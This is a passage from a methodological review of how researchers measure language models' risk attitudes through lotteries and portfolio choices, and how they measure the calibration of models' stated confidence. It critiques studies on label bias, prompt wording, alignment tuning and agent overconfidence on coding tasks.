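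Suppose the gamble is worth 8 tokens to the agent. If it names 10 and the draw is 9, it keeps the gamble when it could have sold it for 9. If it names 6 and the draw is 7, it sells the gamble for 7, which is less than the gamble is worth to it. Naming 8 avoids both mistakes, whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking, so the mechanism doesn't need to assume risk neutrality, as proper scoring rules do. A list of sure amounts with one row drawn for payment is the same mechanism, split into yes-or-no questions.

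With a model, the mechanism's main attraction is that it yields a number from a single reply. Its safeguard against overpricing matters less, because a model that gains nothing from a good sale has no obvious reason to overprice. Describing a payment rule in a prompt may not do much either, as Fang and colleagues' comparison of two scoring rules suggested. Prices are also sensitive to framing. Holt and Laury avoided them because people ask a high price for a lottery they own and offer a low one for a lottery they don't, which makes the same person look risk-seeking as a seller and risk-averse as a buyer.

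Some evidence suggests that choices are more informative than stated prices for models too. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, for its certainty equivalents for gambles over $0, $50 and $100. They also had it choose between two such gambles 3,000 times, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other with a new random one. The gambles that stay longest are the ones the model prefers most. The choices showed the model's preferences in finer detail than the stated amounts did.

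In an investment task, the agent chooses how much of a budget to risk. In a common version, the agent has 10 points and may invest any part of them, with an even chance of getting back 2.5 times the investment or losing it. Each invested point returns 1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral agent invests everything. An agent with r = 0.5 invests 3.3 points and one with r = 1 invests 1.7. The task resembles something a user might delegate, and one reply gives more information than a choice between two options. However, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents both invest all 10 points, so the task doesn't distinguish them, and a model might answer "5" just because half is a common answer. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) put an investment question to many models, repeating it and shuffling the order of the options, and found that some models' answers varied widely between repetitions.

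Finally, the researcher can withhold the odds and show past results. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, presented the same gambles to 20 models either with stated probabilities or as histories of 20 or 100 payoffs. Histories are closer to situations where a model has to judge a risk from records, but its choices then depend on its estimate of the odds as well as its risk attitude. The history may also be misleading, since a payoff with a 10% chance never appears in 12% of histories of 20. Conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning, chose very differently when given histories. Their risk attitude may have changed, or they may have misjudged the frequencies. Histories are most useful as a second step, after the same gambles with stated odds.

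### Loss aversion and probability weighting

A model can prefer the safe option without having the curved utility that r describes. It may give extra weight to losses, or it may treat a stated 50% chance as if it were lower.

Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Ge and colleagues fit a model in which a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λx^σ, where σ sets the curvature and λ sets the weight of losses relative to gains. An agent with λ = 2 and σ = 1, which means no curvature, values a coin toss that wins 12 points or loses 10 at 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4. The agent declines the toss and looks risk-averse, because the toss gains 1 point on average.

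Adding 10 points to every outcome turns the choice into a sure 10 or a coin toss for 22 or nothing. The difference between the options is unchanged, but nobody can lose anything, and the same agent accepts the toss because its expected value is 11. An agent with square-root utility would decline this version as well, since the toss has an expected utility of 2.35, against 3.16 for the sure 10. Offering both versions therefore separates loss aversion from curvature in the utility function.

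Experiments without such mixed gambles can't measure loss aversion, λ. Ge and colleagues' gambles contain only gains or only losses. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options equally, so it can't change which one the agent prefers, only how consistently the agent chooses it. Their fits put λ at 1,000, the highest value they allowed, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but this isn't evidence that these models weigh a lost dollar a thousand times as heavily as a won one. The researchers warn that the fitted parameters can run into their bounds and shouldn't be taken as precise.

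Probability weighting means that an agent acts as if the stated odds were different. The formula in Ge and colleagues' model replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1, nothing changes. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance counts as 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and an 80% chance as 61%. Here is what that does to an agent with no curvature and no loss aversion, using four gambles that Zhu and colleagues took from the classic literature on human choice:

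| Gamble | Sure alternative | Weighted value of gamble | Choice | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | win $3,000 | $2,430 | sure | averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | $13 | gamble | seeking |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | lose $3,000 | −$2,430 | gamble | seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | −$13 | sure | averse |

A researcher would call this agent risk-averse after using only the first gamble and risk-seeking after using only the second. Using even odds doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens is 8.4, which mild curvature would also produce. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on even odds as a limitation. The gambles have to cover low, medium and high probabilities to distinguish weighting from curvature. This matters for bets on answers, where the probability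 of being right can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Separating noise from preference

Models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A choice model divides this behaviour into a preference and an amount of noise. For a fixed gamble and a sure amount s, a simple version is

probability of taking the sure amount = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − c) / μ)),

where c is the certainty equivalent and μ is the noise. When s equals c, the model is equally likely to choose either option. If μ is small, its choices flip abruptly at c; if μ is large, they change gradually.

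Suppose a model prefers a sure 10 tokens to a 50% chance of 20 in 73% of repetitions. It could be clearly risk-averse but noisy (c = 8, μ = 2) or almost risk-neutral and very consistent (c = 9.75, μ = 0.25), since both pairs of values predict 73%. Repeating the question won't distinguish these cases, but offering a sure 7 tokens will, because the first model would accept it 38% of the time and the second practically never. The sure amounts therefore have to lie on both sides of the crossing point.

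To fit the model, the researcher counts how often it took the sure amount, Y times out of n, at each value of s. The best c and μ are those that maximise the sum of

Y × ln(P) + (n − Y) × ln(1 − P)

over all the sure amounts, where P is the predicted probability. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this method for commercial models, whose internals they can't see. For open models they read the logits of the answers "A" and "B" directly. They show that the rule by which a model turns logits into a one-word answer is mathematically the same as the logit model economists have used for human choices since the 1970s. The logit plays the part of utility, and the sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs more or less random, plays the part of noise.

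Combining this rule with CRRA can make a more risk-averse agent look more random, a problem Buchanan and Foster take from earlier work by Apesteguia and Ballester. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or $2, and its choice depends on ten times the difference in expected utility. The predicted share of safe choices is 78% for r = 1.5, 61% for r = 3 and 52% for r = 5. The share falls towards 50% because the CRRA formula shrinks all the utilities towards each other as r grows. The same share can then correspond to two different values of r. Buchanan and Foster avoid this with a utility that is linear in the risk coefficient, and measuring the noise in tokens, as in the formula above, also avoids it.

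Random choices can look like a risk preference. An agent that flips a coin in every row of the Holt and Laury list makes five safe choices on average, while a risk-neutral agent makes four, so the coin-flipper would count as slightly risk-averse. This may be relevant to an experiment with 97 students by Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*. Students who made mistakes while practising with price lists tended to make more risk-averse choices, but there was no such link when people picked one gamble from a short menu. Weak models will probably make such mistakes too, so researchers should report how often a model switches back or chooses A in row 10, as well as how many safe choices it makes.

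### Checks on labels, order and memory

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the labels F and J to the two options. GPT-3.5-turbo chose J more often than F under all three wordings, which gave the odds as decimals, percentages or lists of lottery tickets. GPT-4o showed almost no such bias.

A model that picks J 80% of the time, whatever J stands for, looks strongly risk-averse if the sure option is always J and strongly risk-seeking if the gamble is always J. Assigning the letters at random brings the share of safe choices to 50%, which is better but can still mislead, because it looks like the indifference of a risk-neutral agent. The researcher has to compare the two assignments to see whether the model keeps choosing the same option, which indicates a real preference, or the same letter, which indicates bias. The order of the options has to be swapped separately, since a model may favour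 whichever comes first. Gambles with equal averages, like those of Chen and colleagues, are especially vulnerable, because a small bias is enough to decide a near-tie.

Buchanan and Foster test for bias directly by putting the same investment under both labels. Any departure from an even split is bias, and they include a constant in their estimates to absorb it. They also offer dominated options, investments with both a lower expected return and a higher risk than the alternative. The models they tested almost always rejected these but did worse on the label test, and adding a third, clearly inferior investment to a menu changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. So a model that passes the dominated-option test has shown that it can compare the numbers, but it may still be choosing partly by position.

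Memorisation is a problem specific to models, because the Holt and Laury list appears in many papers and textbooks, often with the human results beside it. A model may reproduce those results without weighing the lotteries. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini play survey respondents in four cities. The questions for Nanjing used the original payoffs to the cent. GPT-4o's estimated r on that list was 0.36 when the prompt was in English and 0.95 when it was in Chinese, so it wasn't simply reciting one stored answer, but we don't know how much the familiar payoffs affected its choices. The prompts also told the models to focus on differences in expected value, which pushes them towards risk neutrality.

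A simple remedy is to multiply every payoff by 1.2, so that the model chooses between a lottery paying $2.40 or $1.92 and one paying $4.62 or $0.12. These amounts are unfamiliar, but the stakes are nearly the same, and under CRRA the intervals for r don't change. If the switching row moves, memory is a likely cause. Ge and colleagues take a similar precaution by altering classic gambles slightly, for example to an 80% chance of $5,000 against a sure $3,500. Larger multipliers test whether the model's risk attitude depends on the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, and some models grew more cautious as the imaginary sums rose.

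If the model answers with a single letter, sampling temperature should affect only the noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so 50 repetitions contain no more information than one, and a faint preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. Taking the majority of three runs, as Song and colleagues did, has a milder version of this effect, since an option chosen in 75% of single runs wins the majority 84% of the time. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature also changes the reasoning and may therefore change the certainty equivalent itself.

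The amount of reasoning can matter more than any of this. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their thinking before answering, probably because they used the explanation to calculate the averages. Ge and colleagues found that asking for one sentence of explanation moved most models closer to the option with the higher average, while asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed that shift. It isn't obvious that either the quick answer or the considered one shows the model's true attitude. If a study goes on to offer bets on the model's own answers, it makes sense to allow the same amount of reasoning in both parts, because otherwise the risk attitude measured with lotteries may not be the one that affects the bets.

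## How stable the measured risk attitudes are

A lottery test assigns a model a number, such as a certainty equivalent or a coefficient r. The number is useful only if it helps predict what the model will do outside the test. A researcher who calls a risk attitude stable might mean that the model answers the same question the same way again, that different tests give the same result, or that a model that is more cautious than others about money is also more cautious in other areas, such as medical treatment. Three large studies bear on these claims, and their main results seem to conflict.

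| Study | Subjects | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI as Decision-Maker* | 50 models | Five methods, each question asked 100 times | Attitudes range from strongly averse to seeking |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models | Hundreds of choices between two portfolios | All 12 models are risk-averse |
| Ge and colleagues | 20 models and 360 people | Three pairs of lotteries in many versions, each asked 10 times | Reasoning models are close to risk-neutral, others vary |

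### Why the results differ

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. The model replied with one letter. The researchers then assumed that a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, has the value

m − β(m² + s²),

and estimated β, which is positive for a risk-averse model. The estimates ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, both small open models.

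This difference can change which portfolio a model should usually pick. Suppose a safer portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. At Qwen's β, the safer portfolio has a value of 4.6 and the riskier one 8.8, so Qwen should usually pick the riskier one. At Ministral's β, the values are 3.6 and 0.1, so Ministral should usually pick the safer one.

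All 12 models may have looked risk-averse partly because of the task. They had to answer without reasoning first, and people who write about personal investing often recommend caution, which could influence how a model completes a prompt about an "annual financial portfolio".

Ge and colleagues used three pairs of plain lotteries. One pair offered a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, another offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and the last offered a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, with three kinds of request for an explanation, and with either stated odds or a history of payoffs.

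The leading commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are trained to reason at length, chose much like an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff (correlations of 0.86 to 1). The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched that agent less closely (correlations below 0.5). Within each group, any two models' choices correlated above 0.8.

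"Close to risk-neutral" is a loose description here, because three pairs of lotteries can't measure risk attitude finely. Take an agent that values a payoff x at x^σ and doesn't distort probabilities. It prefers the 80% chance of 5,000 to the sure 3,500 when

0.8 × 5,000^σ > 3,500^σ, or σ > 0.63.

The same calculation for the other pairs shows that the agent makes every risk-neutral choice as long as σ is between 0.73 and 1.24. On Holt and Laury's list, an agent with a σ of 0.73 would make five safe choices, and one with a σ of 1.24 would make three. The fitted values of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.33 for GPT-5.1 therefore don't show that either model is more cautious, especially as the fit for GPT-5.1 also includes some probability weighting.

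The comparison with people is even weaker. Ge and colleagues read the fitted σ of 0.04 for people as high risk aversion, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 3.81, which covers both extreme risk aversion and extreme risk seeking. The researchers also chose lotteries in which people tend not to pick the option with the higher average payoff, so the low correlation of 0.14 between people and the risk-neutral agent is weak evidence of how people choose in general.

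### Repeating the question and raising the stakes

*AI as Decision-Maker* claims that each model has a stable "risk persona". It asked 50 models, many of them small open ones available by January 2025, to call themselves risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse and to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The models also chose how much of $10 to invest in a gamble, picked one of six gambles, and divided money between a share index fund and Treasury bonds. Their answers varied widely. Average willingness to take risks ranged from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta, and even models from the same family could differ sharply.

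We can't learn much about whether these differences are traits by repeating the same question. If a model's weights are fixed and every question starts a fresh conversation, the same prompt always gives each answer the same probability. Asking 100 times gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities, but doesn't show whether they reflect a trait or a response to an odd phrase in the prompt.

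Changing the stakes is a better test. The researchers multiplied the amounts by 10 and by 100 and checked how well the models' original ranks predicted their new ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the new ranks that the original ranks explain.

| Task | Stakes × 10 | Stakes × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund or Treasury bonds | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Investing part of an endowment | 0.46 | 0.51 |
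| Choosing one of six gambles | 0.64 | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.46 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, so the ranks persist to some extent. But agreement is highest in the index fund question, where the prompt changes least. Only the size of the endowment changes, and the model still replies on a scale from 0 to 10. In the endowment task the model has to name a larger sum, and in the gamble task all the payoffs change.

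### Comparing one method with another

If models have risk personas, those that call themselves risk-averse should also behave cautiously. *AI as Decision-Maker* tests this by regressing the results of the other four tasks on each model's self-description. Compared with models that called themselves risk-neutral, the risk-averse ones reported less willingness to take risks, chose safer gambles and put less into the index fund, but didn't invest significantly less of the endowment. The risk-loving ones reported more willingness to take risks and invested more of the endowment, but didn't choose significantly riskier gambles or put significantly more into the fund. The risk-averse and risk-loving models differed significantly from each other in all four tasks.

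The methods give results in the same direction, at least for models at opposite extremes. The regressions don't show that the methods would give the same coefficient for a single model, and they compare each task with the self-description, not with the other tasks. The 0-to-10 rating is also nearly the same question as the self-description, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about behaviour.

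One of the tasks is ambiguous in a way that could weaken agreement. A model that invests has a 67% chance of losing the amount it bets and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should invest everything. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar invested loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should invest nothing. Two models with the same risk attitude could give opposite answers because they interpret the wording differently.

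### The same portfolios in other words

In a sharper test, Buchanan and Foster re-estimated β for seven open models after replacing the portfolios with a random selection. Separately, they kept the original portfolios and changed the wording. A compact version listed the figures with little other text, and a neutral version replaced phrases such as "you have two options" with "you are comparing". The estimates below are multiplied by 1,000.

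| Model | Original | Other portfolios | Compact wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

With new portfolios, the models kept the same order of risk aversion except that the two Qwen models swapped places, for a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original order. Changing the wording altered the order more, with rank correlations of 0.14 for the compact wording and 0.57 for the neutral wording. Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk-averse model to the least, with an estimate hard to distinguish from risk neutrality.

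Much of the reshuffling is due to that one model. Without it, the rank correlations with the original wording are 0.66 for the compact version and 0.49 for the neutral one. Llama 3.1 8B's β estimate is also unstable because its choices respond very little to differences in value. β is estimated as the model's response to risk divided by its response to return, so when the response to return is small, a slight change in either can change the ratio a lot.

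The position of an option also matters most where risk attitude should decide the choice. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two portfolios in each pair and counted how often an open model chose the same position both times. The model never did this in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It did so in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs where the two portfolios had about equal value according to the fitted formula.

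Letting models reason first doesn't reliably make their measured risk attitudes more stable. When four of the open models explained their thinking before choosing, β fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The position bias grew in three of the four and reversed in the other.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models' choices hardly changed with the order of the lotteries or with a switch from gains to losses. The conversational models were very sensitive to both, more so than the human participants.

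Fitting a risk coefficient to a conversational model can hide this. Under stated odds, the fitted σ was 0.92 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.95 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which look nearly risk-neutral. The conversational models differed from the reasoning models mainly in the parameter for how consistently a model takes the option it values more. That parameter was at or below 159 for all four conversational models and at 1,000, the maximum allowed, for all three reasoning models. Some of what appears as randomness in the fit is probably a predictable reaction to order, which the formula has no term for.

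How the odds are presented can reverse a model's apparent risk attitude. GPT-4.1 had a σ of 0.51 (clearly risk-averse) with stated odds and 1.12 (slightly risk-seeking) with payoff histories. The confidence intervals are far apart (0.50 to 0.70 and 1.09 to 1.16), but the formula fits GPT-4.1's choices poorly in both cases. Part of the change may come from GPT-4.1 misjudging the odds.

Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that mathematical training causes the split. The conversational Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a fitted consistency of 8. The version trained for mathematics reached 1,000, and its σ and probability weighting were both close to the risk-neutral value of 1. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed similar differences between their conversational and reasoning versions.

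The developers of the Olmo 3 models released copies from several stages of training, so researchers can compare the models after each stage. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, then preference tuning, in which it learns to produce the better of two responses, and finally reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the last two stages, and the difference between the conversational and reasoning versions was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The conversational 7B model started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, and the parameter fell from 1,000 to 318, so training on conversation seems to have removed some of the reasoning model's consistency.

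This comparison can't separate what a model has learned to value from what it calculates while answering. A reasoning model usually writes out intermediate steps, so when the odds are stated, it can work out each option's average payoff and choose the larger. Its near-neutrality toward risk may come from a habit of doing this calculation.

### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Developers also train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, which they call alignment. *AI as Decision-Maker* argues that this training makes models risk-averse. But across existing models, a safety ranking explains only about 9% of the variation in their risk ranking on the 0-to-10 question and 8% on the index fund question.

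The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with few built-in restrictions, on 178 example questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. After fine-tuning, the model took less risk in every task.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars invested out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
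| Dollars invested out of 100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Gamble chosen, from 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Amount put into the index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They estimated that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They collected 500 answers per model for each task, but the estimate depends on only five changes in ethics score, one per model, which are too few to establish a general rate. Mistral had the largest rise in ethics score and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o barely changed in either.

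It is also unclear whether fine-tuning made Mistral more cautious or just less responsive. The researchers told several versions of the model which risk attitude to adopt, then asked how much of $10 each would invest.

| Instruction | Original Mistral | Tuned for harmlessness only | Tuned for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | 8.16 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Be risk-neutral | 7.16 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Be risk-averse | 1.78 | 0.10 | 0 |

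*AI as Decision-Maker* concludes that alignment creates a caution that prompts can't easily override. But the model tuned only for harmlessness followed the instructions very well, and invested more than the original when told to love risk. The model tuned for all three goals didn't follow the instructions at all. In the index fund task it invested 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 under the same three instructions, slightly more when told to be averse than when told to be neutral. If the model were only cautious, its investments should still have shifted at least a little in the direction instructed. Training on so few examples may have damaged its ability to follow these prompts. Tuning another copy on the same number of neutral examples would help to check this.

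The study also included a task without lotteries, in which the models read transcripts of calls between company managers and investors about the company's results and judged whether each company planned to spend more or less on investment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original Mistral averaged 0.124 and the version tuned for all three goals averaged 0.001. The researchers interpret the drop as excessive caution carried over into forecasting.

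This would be a poor test of risk attitude even for a person, because reading a transcript doesn't involve taking a gamble. The scoring counts an answer of "no information" as zero, so a model that often gave that answer would also average close to zero. And the scores of the original and tuned versions were almost uncorrelated. If tuning had only made the model more cautious, its scores should have fallen while the companies kept roughly the same order.

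### Moving the attitude on purpose

Plain instructions moved the original Mistral's investment between $1.78 and $8.16 out of $10, as the table above shows. Language can matter too. Song and colleagues' English and Chinese estimates for GPT-4o differ by the equivalent of two safe choices on Holt and Laury's list.

Fine-tuning can set a risk attitude much more precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of portfolio choices, adjusting its weights until the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" matched the gap that a chosen β implied. They then tested it on portfolios that weren't in the training data.

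| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both estimates are close to their targets, but the targets are about four and three and a half standard errors away, not within the 95% confidence intervals as the paper wrongly reports. Training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one label over another when both portfolios were identical. Before training, this model's estimate had changed more with the wording than any other model's, so an unstable attitude in an existing model doesn't rule out a steadier one. However, the test used the same type of portfolio question as the training, so it doesn't show whether the new attitude would carry over to other gambles.

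### A disposition or a reaction to the prompt?

The measured risk attitudes may reflect a disposition, because differences between models persist through some changes to the test. All 21 estimates of β in the three wordings are positive, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B have similar values in each wording. In the 50-model study, models that took more risk at small stakes also tended to take more at large ones.

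One could argue that the measured attitudes are reactions to the prompt, because the differences between models shrink or change order when the wording changes. Across those 21 estimates, differences between models account for 30% of the variation and changes of wording within a model for 70%. We would expect the same split if the estimates were assigned to the models at random. But if we leave out Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B, differences between models account for 73% of the variation, compared with the 29% we would expect from random assignment. Five of the seven models therefore have fairly distinct attitudes in this task, while the other two don't have an attitude that a single prompt could measure.

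The evidence suggests that a model's measured risk attitude is stable when the same test is repeated, which fixed weights nearly guarantee, and that different methods partly agree on which models are more cautious. It doesn't support treating a coefficient from one prompt as a constant of the model. These studies mostly don't test whether models keep the same ranking across domains, since nearly all their questions concern money. A later section describes work by Sun and colleagues that compares three domains.

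Reasoning models have the most stable results, but if this is because they do arithmetic with the stated odds, their bets on their own answers could still differ from what their lottery choices would predict.

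## Comparing stated confidence with the actual hit rate

Lotteries measure a model's risk attitude. The simplest way to study its confidence in its own answers is to leave out the bet. A researcher asks the model questions with known answers, obtains a confidence level for each answer it gives, and compares those levels with the hit rate. Because the model has no bet to accept or decline, its risk attitude can have little effect on the result. However, this method doesn't show whether the model would act on the confidence it reports.

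### Four ways to obtain a confidence level

The researcher can ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, either before it attempts the question or after it has answered. The researcher can instead read a probability from the model's internal scores, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree.

| Method | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the attempt | A forecast of the model's own ability | A reasoning model may solve the task before it replies |
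| Ask after the attempt | A judgement of one particular answer | Replies often bunch between 90% and 100% |
| Read token probabilities | How strongly the model favours one continuation | Many companies don't reveal them |
| Repeat the question | How consistently the model gives the same answer | Cost, and the need to decide which answers are the same |

Asking a model for its confidence before it attempts a task is useful for deciding whether to start the task. Barkan and colleagues showed each model a programming problem, told it not to solve the problem, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for its percentage chance of success. A model that reasons at length in private can solve a short problem before it replies, and then rate a finished answer instead of predicting its success. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their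 short problems.

Asking a model for its confidence after it answers works with any model that can write a number, but the wording of the request affects calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.234 on science questions when it gave one answer with a probability. The error fell to 0.065 when it had to list four candidate answers with a probability for each. Thinking of alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

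Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher reads off the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. Free-text answers are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kadavath and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When a model reasons before answering, the argument it writes makes its final answer nearly certain to follow, so the answer's token probability is a poor guide to whether the argument was sound.

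Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question repeatedly. If 12 of 16 replies name the same city, the model's estimated confidence in that city is 75%. But a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%, as does every model at temperature zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the method relies on the seldom-stated assumption that the spread of a model's answers matches its uncertainty.

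### Early findings and what has changed

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues, among others, found that large models trained only to predict text had token probabilities that matched their hit rates well, at least after temperature scaling. Developers then began training models on human feedback to produce the responses people preferred, which generally made the probabilities less accurate. In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that asking models to state their confidence could recover some of the lost accuracy. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled answers. On questions about common misconceptions, both methods did badly, with errors of 0.350 and 0.445 respectively.

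More recent results don't support a general preference for stated confidence. Matta and colleagues compared three methods on 1,500 short factual questions, using an open Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

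Agreement performed much better here. The model almost always reported near-certainty, so an error of 0.778 means most of its answers were wrong. This result comes from only one model, which is small by commercial standards. Steyvers and Peters also report, from earlier studies, that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. A researcher who needs a confidence level for a new model should therefore compare the methods on that model rather than rely on the ranking from 2023.

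The work that models do has also changed. In 2023 a typical test question took one reply. Models now carry out tasks with dozens of steps, and users want to know early whether a task will succeed.

### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan and colleagues studied both situations in December 2025. For the first, they used all 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python programming problems. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each problem in one attempt. They wrote the programs in separate conversations, and automatic tests checked the results.

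Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual one. Most models still had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates were better than chance at separating the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. When the researchers ordered each family by general ability, overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so they had more room to improve. The newer models were also tested with their reasoning switched off, which isn't how most people would use them for programming.

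The second experiment allowed reasoning. Ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in real software. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, for example to run a command. After each call it estimated its chance of succeeding, and after submitting it gave a final estimate. The instructions said that it would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether it fixed the fault.

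For most of the models, the estimates did not improve as the model learned more about the task. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident on average as they worked, which made them more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones for only four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

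The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then dropped below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which helped distinguish those tasks, but it then also rose gradually on tasks they later failed. This may be because a long task gives many small signs of progress, such as a command that runs without an error, and few signs that the final tests will fail. Several Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better after they had submitted their work and had to look back at it.

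The rise in mean confidence is a calibration error even if we don't know which tasks succeeded. If a model is well calibrated at every step, its mean confidence across all the tasks equals its final hit rate at every step, so the mean stays constant. Any rise in confidence on some tasks must be offset by a fall on others. Barkan and colleagues kept each finished task in the average at its last estimate, so the rise did not come from easy tasks finishing early and dropping out.

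### How people compare

People are overconfident too, so a model's overconfidence doesn't by itself make it worse than a human adviser. In 2025 Cash and colleagues asked people and models how confident they were before and after answering trivia questions and questions about hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, the models' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's or better. Many models were also more overconfident after answering than before, much like the Sonnet models midway through a programming task.

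In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had 17 human teams play a quiz tournament against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The clues in each question became gradually easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer, so it had to judge when it knew enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams, especially early in a question.

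The questions put the models at a disadvantage, however. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence, and revised the clues until it guessed wrongly on all but the last one or two. The instructions encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Nobody rewrote questions to mislead the human players in the same way, so the tournament shows that people can be better calibrated than models on questions designed to fool a model, a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract.

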